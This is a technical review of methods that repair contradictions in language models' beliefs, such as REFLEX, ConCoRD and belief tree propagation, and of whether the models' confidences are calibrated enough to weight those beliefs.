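The solver rejects "spiders give live birth", although it has the highest confidence of the three beliefs. If the graph had contained only the two answers and the multiple-choice rule, the solver would have rejected the giraffe, with a penalty of 0.80, and chosen the spider. Adding either the argument about mammals or the negated spider statement is enough to change the answer to the giraffe.

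Entailer would also choose the giraffe here, because the spider has no acceptable proof. But it would leave the belief that spiders give live birth unchanged, whereas REFLEX corrects it.

Sometimes the solution with the lowest total penalty breaks a rule. REFLEX deletes any rule that the new labels break, so the final graph never contains a contradiction. This can remove a bad inference, as in one case from the paper where the solver kept the model's strong beliefs and rejected a faulty rule that conflicted with them.

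### Consistency rose but accuracy did not

Kassner and colleagues used three sets of test questions to compare REFLEX with Entailer's direct answers, which are the options the model was most confident in.

| Test set | Questions | Consistency, direct | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| OBQA | 500 | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
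| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

Consistency rose on every set, but the changes in accuracy add up to only about five more correct answers out of 1,623, which could easily be due to chance.

Accuracy rose more on the EntailmentBank development set, from 78.6% to 81.8%, but the researchers had used that set to choose nine settings, such as the weights of the different kinds of rule and the depth of the graph. Most of the gain disappeared on test questions from the same collection. The development set has only about 190 questions, so a gain of 3.2 points is about six questions, and tuning nine settings could produce that without improving the method on new questions.

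The rise in consistency is largely expected, because the solver is designed to reduce the total weight of broken rules, and the consistency score is based on how many rules remain broken. The solver's task doesn't involve the correct answer, and it would make almost any set of labels more consistent, including random ones.

The score can also rise because the system believes fewer statements. Only applicable rules are counted, so rejecting a rule's premise removes that rule from the score. Suppose 100 rules apply and 13 are broken, so consistency is 87%. If the solver rejects a premise in ten of the broken rules, 90 rules apply and three are broken, which raises consistency to 96.7%. This would happen whether the ten premises were true or false.

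Many contradictions also never affected the direct answers. A model that accepts both "giraffe" and "spider" breaks the multiple-choice rule, but the comparison method picks the more confident of the two. Resolving the contradiction improves accuracy only if it changes which answer is chosen. A typical graph has hundreds of statements, many of them several steps away from any answer, so the solver can make many repairs without changing the chosen answer.

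Finally, REFLEX adds little new information. BeliefBank and ConCoRD used relations from outside the question-answering model, but in REFLEX one model gives the answers, writes the premises and judges the inferences. The premises can still help if the model is more accurate about them than about the answer, but if it is wrong about a topic, the premises will often contain the same error.

Newer models also improved more in consistency than in accuracy. A simpler version of the method by Salla and colleagues changed any answer that conflicted with earlier ones to "unknown". On average across five models, this raised the share of question sets without contradictions from 0.52 to 0.84, but accuracy rose only from 0.77 to 0.78. The full method, in which the model revises conflicting answers, reached 0.91 for consistency and 0.81 for accuracy, but the model could use given facts in its revisions,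 which REFLEX lacks.

### Which rules made the difference

Kassner and colleagues also removed one kind of rule at a time, ran the solver, and measured consistency on the full graph. They used the EntailmentBank development set, where the direct answers were 87.5% consistent.

| Rules given to the solver | Consistency |
|---|---|
| All | 96.1 |
| Without the multiple-choice rule | 95.8 |
| Without the rules from premises to conclusions | 93.8 |
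| Without the "exactly one" links | 90.4 |

The links between statements and their negations mattered most. Removing them eliminated about two-thirds of the gain. Much of the improvement therefore came from keeping the system from accepting, or rejecting, both a statement and its negation, and less from chains of reasoning.

Consistency is a poor measure of the multiple-choice rule's importance, although by that measure the rule seems to matter least. For a question with four options, the rule adds seven constraints: one requires at least one answer to be true, and six each forbid a pair of answers from both being true. Breaking a few of these hardly changes a percentage calculated over the whole graph, even though this rule makes the answers compete. The table has no accuracy figures, so it can't show which rules helped REFLEX choose correctly.

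### Why answers stayed wrong

The researchers examined 50 EntailmentBank questions that REFLEX answered incorrectly and found five main causes.

| Cause | Approximate share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | 30% | REFLEX concluded that a human cannot survive the loss of a lung. It had no rule that a person with two lungs can survive losing one. |
| False belief | 30% | The model believed that reservoirs always provide freshwater. |
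| Bad rule | 10% | Some animals catch prey with trickery and a spider is an animal, so spiders catch their prey with trickery. |
| Ambiguous statement | 10% | The model took "always" literally and rejected glaciers as a permanent source of freshwater. |
| Several valid answers | 10% | Both oxygen and water could fill a beach ball. |

These shares are rough. Kassner and colleagues write that they add up to more than 100% because a question can have several causes, but the listed figures add up to about 90%.

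A better solver would fix few of these errors, because a solver can't use a missing rule and will usually keep a false belief that the model is confident in. The last two causes are partly problems with the questions, which suggests that REFLEX's true accuracy is slightly higher than its score. The same is presumably true of the direct answers.

In the worst example, the repair turned a correct belief into a false one. The question asked which type of water reservoir could always provide freshwater, and the correct option was mountain glaciers. The model correctly rejected river deltas, but it strongly believed that a river delta is a kind of reservoir and that a reservoir could always provide freshwater. Together, these two beliefs imply that river deltas could always provide freshwater.

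Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the model held the two premises at 0.95 and 0.92, accepted the inference at 0.90, and rejected the conclusion about river deltas at 0.70. Reversing that rejection carries the smallest penalty, so the solver accepts the conclusion. This replaces a correct belief with a false one because the model was more confident in the two false premises.

On the same question, the model initially accepted glaciers as an answer. It also believed that glaciers would not always be there, so the solver reversed its label for glaciers too. The model's labels for deltas and glaciers had both matched the answer key, and the repair made both wrong.

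REFLEX succeeded on another question with the same structure. The model believed that heating ice makes it melt, that melting results in a puddle, and that these premises imply that heating ice will leave a puddle, but it rejected that conclusion. The solver reversed the conclusion, this time correctly. An "exactly one" link also helped, because the model had rejected both the conclusion and its negation. But such a link shows only that one of the two labels is wrong. The solver would need information from outside the graph to distinguish the true premises about ice from the false ones about reservoirs.

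Asking more questions might provide some of the missing evidence. A premise in REFLEX usually supports only the statement it was written for, so a false premise may have only one consequence in the graph. If the graph had also included the consequence that the ocean provides freshwater, the model would probably have rejected it, and keeping the belief about reservoirs would have carried a larger penalty. BeliefBank benefited from this kind of evidence as its answers accumulated. Kassner and colleagues suggest keeping one graph across many questions, mainly to make the answers more consistent with each other.

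*Summary of “Language Models with Rationality” (REFLEX system)* (2023), a set of University of Rochester lecture slides, argues that the statements are also worded too loosely for reliable rules. For example, "heating ice will leave a puddle" is false of dry ice, and "giraffes give live birth" leaves out that this happens only when a giraffe gives birth. The solver treats each statement as either true or false, so it can't represent one that is usually true or true in one sense.

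The lecturer also points out that the method relies on exactly one option being correct. The paper proposes handling open-ended questions by first having a model generate candidate answers. If all the candidates were wrong, the multiple-choice rule would still force the system to accept at least one.

### The cost of building a graph

Solving the MaxSAT problem takes less than a millisecond per question, but building the graph takes far longer. A typical graph has about 600 nodes according to the appendix, although the main text gives an average of just over 350. Each call to expand or score a node takes about two seconds, so five levels would take about ten seconds if all the calls at each depth ran in parallel. Kassner and colleagues estimate several minutes for running the calls one after another, but 600 calls of two seconds each would take 20 minutes.

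Faster hardware and models would reduce these times, but a system that writes hundreds of extra claims for each question will still take much longer than one that only checks existing answers. The solver checks by Salla and colleagues increased running time by about 30%, or about 50% including repairs. The inference step is also fast in later systems. For example, *FactCorrector* computes the probabilities for each graph in under 0.05 seconds.

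### What the explanation is faithful to

Kassner and colleagues claim that the repaired graph faithfully explains how REFLEX as a whole reached its answer. The claim is justified in an important sense, because the solver's labels determine that answer. If a user changed a belief or a weight and reran the solver, any effect on the answer would follow from the stated penalties.

However, the final graph omits part of the explanation. The solver compared the costs of all the beliefs and rules, including rules that REFLEX then deleted because they conflicted with the solution. A user who sees only the surviving chain for the winning answer would miss the evidence against it. In the river-delta case, the chain would look consistent, with no sign that the model had originally rejected its conclusion. A full explanation would include the graph before the repair and the costs of the alternatives.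 With hundreds of nodes, that would be hard to read, and the researchers did not test whether users found the graphs helpful.

The graph also doesn't show how the language model reached its answers. In the ice example, the model accepted the premises and the inference but rejected the conclusion, so its direct answer can't have come from that argument. The argument became the reason for the final answer only when the solver used it.

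Even when a model's beliefs are consistent, one may not depend on another inside the model. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, tested for this dependence by editing a model's weights to change one belief, then checking which other beliefs changed. Their version of a "belief graph" has an arrow from the first belief to each belief that changed with it. Many of the arrows made no sense, and a few beliefs influenced a large share of the others. The models were small, with about 100 million parameters, and some of the odd connections may have come from the editing method. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that REFLEX's logical links show how the model works internally.

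### Belief graphs on newer models

Kassner and colleagues expected their design to work with larger models, which could write and judge premises in response to ordinary prompts, but they did not test this. Several later systems use related graphs, but none repeats REFLEX's full procedure of jointly repairing contradictions across competing answers.

One close relative represents arguments for and against a single claim. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, had a model write one argument supporting a claim and one attacking it, and sometimes a further pair for each of those. The model scores each argument from 0 to 1, and a fixed formula combines the scores. If the claim starts at v, its support is s and its attack is a, then its final score is

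v + (1 − v)(s − a) if s is larger, or v − v(a − s) if a is larger

For example, a claim that starts at 0.5, with support of 0.85 and an attack of 0.70, ends at 0.575. The system labels a claim true if its final score is above 0.5. Because the formula is fixed, a user can dispute an argument's score and see exactly how the result changes.

Freedman and colleagues tested two versions. In one, every claim started at a neutral 0.5, so only the arguments counted. In the other, each claim started at the model's own confidence in it. The table gives each version's accuracy at whichever depth worked better, on sets of 500 claims.

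| Model and claims | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Arguments only | Arguments and own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, medical | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o mini, medical | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o mini, multi-step | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini, common misconceptions | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

When only the arguments counted, accuracy was 9 or 10 points lower than with the direct answer on three of the four tests. Adding the model's confidence recovered most of the loss. The explanation was faithful in both versions, but in the more accurate version, part of the explanation was that the model already believed the claim. REFLEX makes a similar compromise by including the model's confidence in each answer among its penalties.

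*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, a system that uses clinical guidelines to build one general graph of arguments for each treatment for glioblastoma, a brain tumor. It reuses these graphs for every patient, removing the arguments that don't apply, instead of building a new graph for each case. ArgEval performed about as well as a reasoning model used directly and cost much less to run on each case. If a doctor corrects an argument, the correction also affects later patients to whom that argument applies. But the arguments come from the guidelines, so they don't show what the model itself believes, which was the aim of REFLEX.

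Weir and colleagues pursue the same aim with microtheories, which reuse facts across questions. They criticize belief graphs for showing only disconnected parts of a model's knowledge. When they collected facts from GPT-4 for science questions, more than half were duplicates or followed from other facts, so a system that starts again for each question probably repeats a lot of work. However, microtheories have no step for repairing contradictions.

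REFLEX resolves its belief graph by labeling every statement true or false, even when the evidence is nearly balanced. *FactReasoner* (2025) instead computes a probability for each claim and leaves a claim at 0.5 if nothing supports or contradicts it. FactReasoner's evidence comes from retrieved passages, so it can correct false beliefs that a model holds consistently.

*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) suggests when repair can work without such outside evidence. In tests on relations among 11 to 51 objects, such as their order along a line, no model was fully consistent, although DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini did better than smaller models. Repairing the graph of answers recovered the truth when errors were sparse. This is an easier case than REFLEX's, because these relations follow exact rules, unlike most statements about reservoirs or ice.

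Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, tested whether models such as o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could identify which statements in a set fit together and which conflict. Reasoning models gave promising results from a single prompt. The experiment used artificial statements and did not measure whether the resulting beliefs were true, which matters because the most coherent beliefs can be false. The paper's own example includes the true statements that the Dutch parliament and prime minister are in The Hague, along with rival claims about the capital. Although the capital is Amsterdam, the most coherent solutions all accept that it is The Hague, because that claim fits so well with the two true statements.

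## The assumption that the model's confidences are calibrated

When beliefs conflict, a solver keeps some and rejects others based on the model's confidence in each. Hou and colleagues object that earlier methods, including ConCoRD, maieutic prompting, Entailer and REFLEX, treat the model's truth values or probabilities as calibrated when they generally are not. Even statements to which a model assigns 100% probability are sometimes false.

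The objection holds for the basic procedure but applies less to the published systems, most of which adjust the confidences or how much weight they get. These adjustments differ in what they can correct, and most need labeled data.

### Where the assumption enters

A system that picks its most confident answer needs only the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would not change its choice. A solver adds confidences together, so their sizes matter too.

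Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.95 to a false claim and 0.6 to each of two true claims, and the false claim contradicts both true ones. To eliminate every contradiction, the solver must drop either the false claim or both true claims. If the raw confidences are used as weights, dropping the false claim removes 0.95 of weight and dropping the two true claims removes 1.2, so the solver keeps the true claims.

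REFLEX does not use raw confidences. Its model's scores bunched up near 0 and 1, so Kassner and colleagues replaced each confidence c with

e^(9(c − 1))

This spreads out the top of the scale and compresses the rest. The gap between 0.9 and 1.0 grows from 0.1 to 0.59, while the gap between 0.5 and 0.6 shrinks to less than 0.02. In the example, the penalty is now about 0.64 for dropping the false claim and about 0.05 for dropping the two true ones. The solver therefore keeps the false claim, even though the model's beliefs, their order and the contradictions haven't changed.

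Maieutic prompting also keeps the false claim. If the model answers "true" with probability p for a claim and 1 − p for its negation, the method's belief weight is 2p − 1. The false claim then has a weight of 0.90, and the two true claims have a combined weight of 0.40.

Raw weights favor the true claims because using them is nearly the same as counting the beliefs on each side. Any two beliefs held with confidence above 0.5 together outweigh any single belief, however confident the model is in it. A belief held at 0.5, on which the model is undecided, still gets half the maximum weight.

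### The weights that calibration would justify

If the confidences are calibrated and the errors are independent, probability theory gives the right weights. A claim with confidence p is then true with probability p and false with probability 1 − p. Leaving the contradictions aside for a moment, the probability of a complete assignment of true and false is the product of these numbers, one for each claim. Reversing a claim replaces p with 1 − p in that product. In logarithms, the loss is

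log p − log(1 − p) = log(p / (1 − p))

This weight is the log-odds of the claim. A solver that minimizes the total log-odds of the reversed claims finds the most probable assignment that obeys the rules. ConCoRD starts from these weights because it multiplies odds and then takes logarithms.

In the example, the log-odds are 2.94 for the false claim and 0.41 for each of the two true ones, or 0.81 combined. So the theoretically correct weights also keep the false claim.

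That would be a sensible choice if the confidences were calibrated. There are three ways to avoid a contradiction:

| Outcome | Probability before ruling out contradictions |
|---|---|
| Only the 0.95 claim is true | 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 |
| Both 0.6 claims are true and the 0.95 claim is false | 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 |
| The 0.95 claim is false and so is at least one of the others | 0.05 × 0.64 = 0.032 |

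These add up to 0.202, of which 0.152 is about 75%, so the claim held at 0.95 would be true in about three out of four such conflicts. A method that always favored the two weaker claims would therefore usually be wrong. The example describes one of the remaining cases, where the claim held at 0.95 is false.

Raw weights do better only if the model is overconfident. Suppose that 60% of the claims held at 0.6 are true, but fewer than 95% of those held at 0.95 are. The two sides balance when the odds of the stronger claim equal 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a probability of 69%. If fewer than 69% of the claims held at 0.95 are true, the correct weights favor the two weaker claims, as the raw weights do.

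Independence is a separate and doubtful assumption, because a model that is wrong about one claim is often wrong about related claims too.

### Why confident errors do the most damage

The next table shows how many true claims held at 0.6 it takes to outweigh one false claim.

| Confidence in the false claim | Raw weights | Log-odds | REFLEX's rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 8 | 24 |
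| 0.99 | 2 | 12 | 34 |
| 0.999 | 2 | 18 | 37 |

Log-odds have no upper limit, so a claim with a confidence of exactly 1 gets infinite weight and no amount of contrary evidence can overturn it. Yet Hou and colleagues warn about these very statements. REFLEX's weights for beliefs cannot exceed 1, but it gives low-confidence beliefs so little weight that even several together can rarely outweigh a confident one.

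The same amount of overconfidence also does more harm near the top of the scale. If a model assigns 0.8 to claims that are true 70% of the time, their log-odds are 1.39 instead of 0.85. If it assigns 0.99 to claims that are true 89% of the time, their log-odds are 4.60 instead of 2.09. Both errors are ten percentage points, but the second adds more than four times as much excess weight.

A confident error can also cause other errors. In REFLEX's river-delta case, two false premises held with high confidence overturned a correct belief. Kassner and colleagues cite high confidence as one reason REFLEX left other false beliefs uncorrected.

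### What the methods do about it

BeliefBank multiplies all the model's confidences by a single learned number. Kassner and colleagues also searched a grid of values for two rule weights, one for backward rules and one for all the others, and kept the pair that gave the highest F1 on 1,072 labeled facts about seven entities.

Multiplying every confidence by the same number changes the weight of beliefs relative to the rules, but not relative to each other. In the example above, it would scale both sides equally and leave the verdict unchanged. If the rules were soft, it could at most make the solver leave a contradiction in place.

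ConCoRD's trade-off parameter β has the same limitation. ConCoRD multiplies every answer's log-odds by β and every relation's penalty by 1 − β. Mitchell and colleagues tuned β separately for each set of questions and got very different values.

| Questions | Model | Tuned β | Labeled questions used for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank | Macaw-Large | 0.75 | 1,072 |
| BeliefBank | Macaw-3B | 0.80 | 1,072 |
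| Images (ConVQA) | LXMERT | 0.21 | 123,746 |
| Images (ConVQA) | ViLT | 0.40 | 123,746 |
| Natural Questions | T5, three sizes | 0.07 to 0.11 | 1,576 |

At Macaw-3B's value, the penalty is about 3.7 for reversing an answer given with 99% confidence, and about 0.9 for leaving in place a contradiction that the NLI model predicts with 99% confidence. Overturning the answer therefore takes five such contradictions, compared with one at LXMERT's value.

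Calibration is probably only part of the reason β varies so much. On Natural Questions, relations to the added source sentences deserved a lot of trust. The formula also exaggerates confidence when a question has exactly two candidate answers. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the first is four times as probable, but their factors are 4 and 0.25, a ratio of 16. A low β on the image questions may partly offset this exaggeration.

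Mitchell and colleagues also rescale the candidates' probabilities to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02 would become 0.75 and 0.25, which makes a model that is unsure of both candidates look fairly sure of one. Changing β can't separate this case from real confidence, because the rescaled probabilities can be the same in both.

The tuned settings carried over to new questions of the same kind. Macaw-3B's F1 was 0.940 on the tuning facts and 0.931 on the test facts, which concern different animals and plants. But nobody tested the BeliefBank setting on image questions, and the gap between 0.80 and 0.21 suggests it would do badly there. The researchers varied both of ConCoRD's settings for ViLT and found that at some values of β, no confidence threshold for relations gave good results.

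REFLEX has the most settings. Its exponent of 9 changes the weights of beliefs relative to each other, which a single multiplier cannot do. Rules from premises to conclusions have a larger exponent, 36, so a rule scored at 0.95 weighs only 0.17. A belief held at 0.95 weighs 0.64, so if the two conflict, the solver would break the rule rather than reverse the belief. Two of the nine listed settings have no effect because they are exponents for rules whose raw score is always 1.

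Kassner and colleagues tuned these settings once and used them on all three test sets. Most of the accuracy gain seen on the tuning questions disappeared on the test sets, so the settings may have fitted the tuning questions rather than the model's general pattern of overconfidence.

None of this tuning checks calibration directly. BeliefBank and ConCoRD choose the values that make the final answers most accurate on the tuning questions. These values can compensate for bad confidences on average even if the claims given a confidence of 0.9 are not true 90% of the time.

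Maieutic prompting's negation test needs no labels and can expose a bias toward answering "true" on any topic. Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.95 for a claim and 0.80 for its negation. If asked only about the claim, the model would seem very sure of it. The test also asks about the negation, and because the model accepts both statements, the method does not use the claim as direct evidence.

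This might have helped with Macaw, whose "yes" answers in BeliefBank were right only about 54% of the time. Calibrated confidences in those answers would average about 0.54, barely better than undecided. But the negation test can't detect false beliefs that the model holds consistently, and those confident errors matter most. The experiments also used some labels, since Jung and colleagues chose the method's other settings on labeled development sets of 402 to 2,544 questions.

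### Base models and post-training

Early evidence on calibration was encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) was one of several papers to find that calibration on multiple-choice questions improves with model size. It also introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to "true" when it is shown a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct. Most consistency methods measure belief in a similar way.

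Later work explains why such results may not apply to the models people use today. A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training with example conversations, human preferences and, more recently, automatic checks of whether answers are right.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 evaluations of base and post-trained models with up to 72 billion parameters, using mathematics problems, trivia and hard factual questions. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped those that gave the same answer, and took the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small models did about as well as large ones. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

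The researchers argue that base models tend to be calibrated because training on text prediction removes simple, systematic errors in confidence. If a base model were 70% confident on questions that it got right 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from its favorite answers would improve its predictions, so training should already have made that shift. Training can do this only if the model can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Training that rewards preferred responses doesn't have the same effect. In one family of models based on Mistral-7B, the version trained on example conversations stayed fairly well calibrated, but the version also trained on preferences did not.

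Step-by-step reasoning breaks calibration for a related reason, because the model doesn't know its answer until it has worked through the problem. Base models that reasoned this way about mathematics were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. If claims with a 60% share of the samples are true 98% of the time, a solver should give each a log-odds weight of 3.9 instead of 0.4, which is enough for one such claim to outweigh a false claim held at 0.95 confidence.

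Calibration also depends on the set of questions. For instance, Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect a model to be calibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Consistency methods may face a similar problem. They ask a model to write claims supporting both the right and the wrong answer, and a model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions may not be well calibrated on these claims.

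### How far off the confidences are

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. For three of their four measures, they asked the model about each option separately, much as a consistency method does, so it had to judge three false answers for every true one.

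They measured expected calibration error. To compute it, they sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence, took the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of answers that were correct, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A model that was completely confident in all four options would have an error of 75 points. The table shows averages over the six models.

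| Source of the confidence | Base models | Post-trained models in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each option's letter | 6 | 22 |
| Probability of "true" for each option | 10 | 29 |
| Percentage stated by the model | 39 | 61 |
| Verbal rating, from "very low" to "very high" | 34 | 50 |

On average, post-training made calibration worse on every measure, although it raised accuracy by about five points. Calibration worsened much more in some models than in others. The calibration error for the probability of "true" rose from 3 to 11 points in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 2 to 65 points in the smallest Gemma model.

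An error of this size can reverse a solver's decision. If claims held at 0.95 were overconfident by 29 points, they would be true 66% of the time, just under the 69% below which two calibrated claims at 0.6 should outweigh one of them. But if the claims at 0.6 were also overconfident by 29 points, they would be true 31% of the time, and the solver should not favor them. The right decision depends on how overconfidence varies with the stated confidence, which an average error does not show.

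The models' confidences also conflicted with each other. Only one of the four options can be right, so the confidences should add up to 100%. When the chat presented each option as the model's own earlier answer, the total averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the measure. When it presented the option as coming from the user, the total was 135% to 243%.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this difference "ownership bias". When confidence was measured as the probability of "true", attributing an answer to the model itself raised it by about 16 points on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, at about 8 points. The remedy, which needs no labels, is to present each claim as if the user had written it. A consistency method that has a model write explanations should therefore not ask the model to judge them as its own work in the same conversation. Even when claims were presented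 as the user's, most of the models remained overconfident.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that normal training objectives would produce errors even if the training text contained none. They asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three answered, and none gave the right title or year. Training that favors an answer over "I don't know" encourages confident guesses like these.

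### Reasoning models

Developers now train many reasoning models by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check. The reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so it does nothing to discourage unjustified confidence. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes worse calibration as a known effect of such training. It also finds that a model can give the same answer to the same question with different stated confidences. If the confidence is sampled only once, the weight the solver uses is therefore partly random.

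One remedy is to reward calibration as well. *CALIBER* (2026) adds a reward based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). If a model is right 70% of the time, stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21, while stating 1.0 gives 0.30. The model therefore does best by stating its actual chance of being right. According to *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), calibration training leaves a model uncertain in cases where it had been confidently wrong. This is the most useful change for a solver because it gives less weight to the most damaging errors.

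Training can improve a model's calibration even on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on, but a large error remains. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a training method called CalibSFT. In one test, the model answered each question several times, and its confidence was the average it stated in the responses that gave the most common answer. Training reduced the calibration error from 17.6 to 9.7 points on questions like those used in training, and from 30.5 to 18.2 on other kinds. The remaining 18.2-point error is about the same as the model's error on the first group of questions before training.

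Another test in the same paper used the probabilities the model assigned to the digits of its stated confidence. Training lowered the Brier score on unfamiliar questions from 31.2 to 22.8, where lower is better and always stating 50% would score 25. Before training, those confidences were therefore worse than no information, and a solver would have done better to give every belief the same weight.

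### When a service returns only text

Many commercial services do not reveal the probabilities of individual words, so a consistency method needs another source of confidence. The simplest is to ask the model for a number. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stated confidences cluster near the top of the range regardless of performance. If every belief gets a confidence of 95%, all beliefs have equal weight, and every formula discussed above reduces to counting them.

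A method in the same paper reads an estimate of accuracy from the model's internal activity and steers the stated confidence to match, which reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. The method requires access to the model's internals, so users of a text-only service can't apply it.

Another option is to measure confidence as the share of "yes" answers over repeated queries, but a model that answers "yes" 20 times out of 20 has a confidence of 1 and an infinite log-odds weight. A common fix is to add one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no", which gives 21/22, or about 0.95, and a weight of 3.0. This method also requires many queries, since asking 20 times about each of the 600 statements in a typical REFLEX graph would take 12,000.

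Researchers disagree about which source of confidence is best. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, while Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that agreement among sampled answers was better than stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews these results and shows that the source that appears best can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers are identical. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also warns that a model's word probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. Weights tuned for one source therefore need retuning for another, even if the model and questions stay the same.

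A method can also work without confidences. Salla and colleagues' solver checks use supplied facts, and Gui and Shen's method reverses as few answers as possible.

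## Treating confidence as noisy evidence: belief tree propagation

Belief tree propagation (BTProp), released in June 2024, treats a language model's confidences like the results of an unreliable medical test. A doctor who knows how often a test is positive in sick people and in healthy people can work out how much a positive result should count. Hou and colleagues similarly measure how often the model gives high scores to true statements and to false ones, then use those frequencies instead of the confidences themselves.

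BTProp is designed to detect hallucinations, which are false statements in text written by a language model. Like maieutic prompting, it builds a tree of claims below each target statement. It then computes a probability that the target is true, whereas maieutic prompting uses a solver to label the target "true" or "false".

### Three ways to generate claims

The paper's example is a statement about Mount Everest that combines two facts: the air pressure there and the temperature at which water freezes. BTProp has three ways to generate claims from a statement:

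- The model splits the statement into separate facts, here one about pressure and one about freezing.
- The model writes premises that support or contradict the statement. For the freezing point, it wrote that low pressure has only a limited effect.
- The model proposes corrected versions. It turns the key detail into a question, answers the question five times with some randomness, and rewrites the statement to fit each answer. If an answer agrees with the original statement, the "correction" just repeats it.

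The model first tries to split the statement. If the statement contains only one fact, the model picks one of the other two strategies, using rules and examples in the prompt. BTProp can then expand the new claims in the same way, up to a depth of two.

A split statement is true exactly when all its parts are true. For premises and corrections, an NLI model compares each claim separately with the statement above it in the tree, so BTProp, like maieutic prompting, can't combine premises.

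Most claims get their score from a "True or False?" question. Corrections automatically get a score of 1, because the model has just given them as its answers. Hou and colleagues report that this saves many queries without making the results worse.

### What a high score is worth

BTProp's statistical model is a hidden Markov tree. The hidden variables are whether each statement is true, and the observed variables are the language model's scores for the statements. Each score depends on whether its statement is true, which in turn depends on whether the statement above it in the tree is true.

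The researchers used 120 labeled examples from WikiBio-GPT3, a set of machine-written biographies, to estimate how scores relate to truth. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two if true and false statements are assumed to be equally common, as in BTProp.

| Score | Share of true statements | Share of false statements | Chance that the statement is true |
|---|---|---|---|
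| Below 0.2 | 12% | 30% | 29% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 10% | 15% | 40% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 8% | 13% | 38% |
| 0.9 or more | 65% | 32% | 67% |

(One sentence in the paper assigns the 65% to false statements, but its table has it under true ones.)

Almost a third of false statements scored 0.9 or more, so even a statement with the highest scores has only a 67% chance of being true. A score of 0.8 is evidence against a statement, because false statements get such scores more often than true ones.

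This is a form of recalibration, and it needs labeled data. Unlike BeliefBank's single multiplier, it can correct different parts of the confidence scale by different amounts. It also limits how much any one belief can count, which log-odds weights do not. Any score from 0.9 up to and including 1 multiplies the odds of truth by 65/32, or about 2.

### Passing the evidence up the tree

Suppose the target statement is that water freezes at about 0 °C on the summit of Everest. This is true, but the model scores it at only 0.1. From the table, its chance of being true starts at 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.30), or 0.29.

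The tree contains two other claims. The target entails the first, that water at −10 °C would freeze there, and the model scores it at 0.95. The target contradicts the second, that water freezes there only at −20 °C, and the model scores it at 0.1.

BTProp calculates how likely these three scores would be if the target were true and if it were false. If the target is true, the entailed claim must be true and the contradicting claim must be false. If the target is false, either claim could be true or false, and BTProp gives each possibility a probability of 0.5, a value that was chosen rather than estimated from data.

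| Evidence | If the target is true | If the target is false |
|---|---|---|
| Target scored 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Entailed claim scored 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.485 |
| Contradicting claim scored 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.21 |
| Product | 0.0234 | 0.0306 |

The chance that the target is true is now 0.0234 / (0.0234 + 0.0306), or 0.43. A second pair of claims with the same relations and scores would change the products to

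0.0234 × 0.65 × 0.30 = 0.00456 and 0.0306 × 0.485 × 0.21 = 0.00311

and raise the chance to 0.59. BTProp would now rate the target as more likely true than false, although the model's direct answer was a fairly firm "false".

For a larger tree, BTProp starts at the bottom and works up. Each statement u gets two numbers, β(true, u) and β(false, u), which measure how well each truth value explains the scores of u and everything below it. For premises and corrections, the rule is

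β(z, u) = p(score of u | z) × the product, over each claim v below u, of [p(v true | z) β(true, v) + p(v false | z) β(false, v)]

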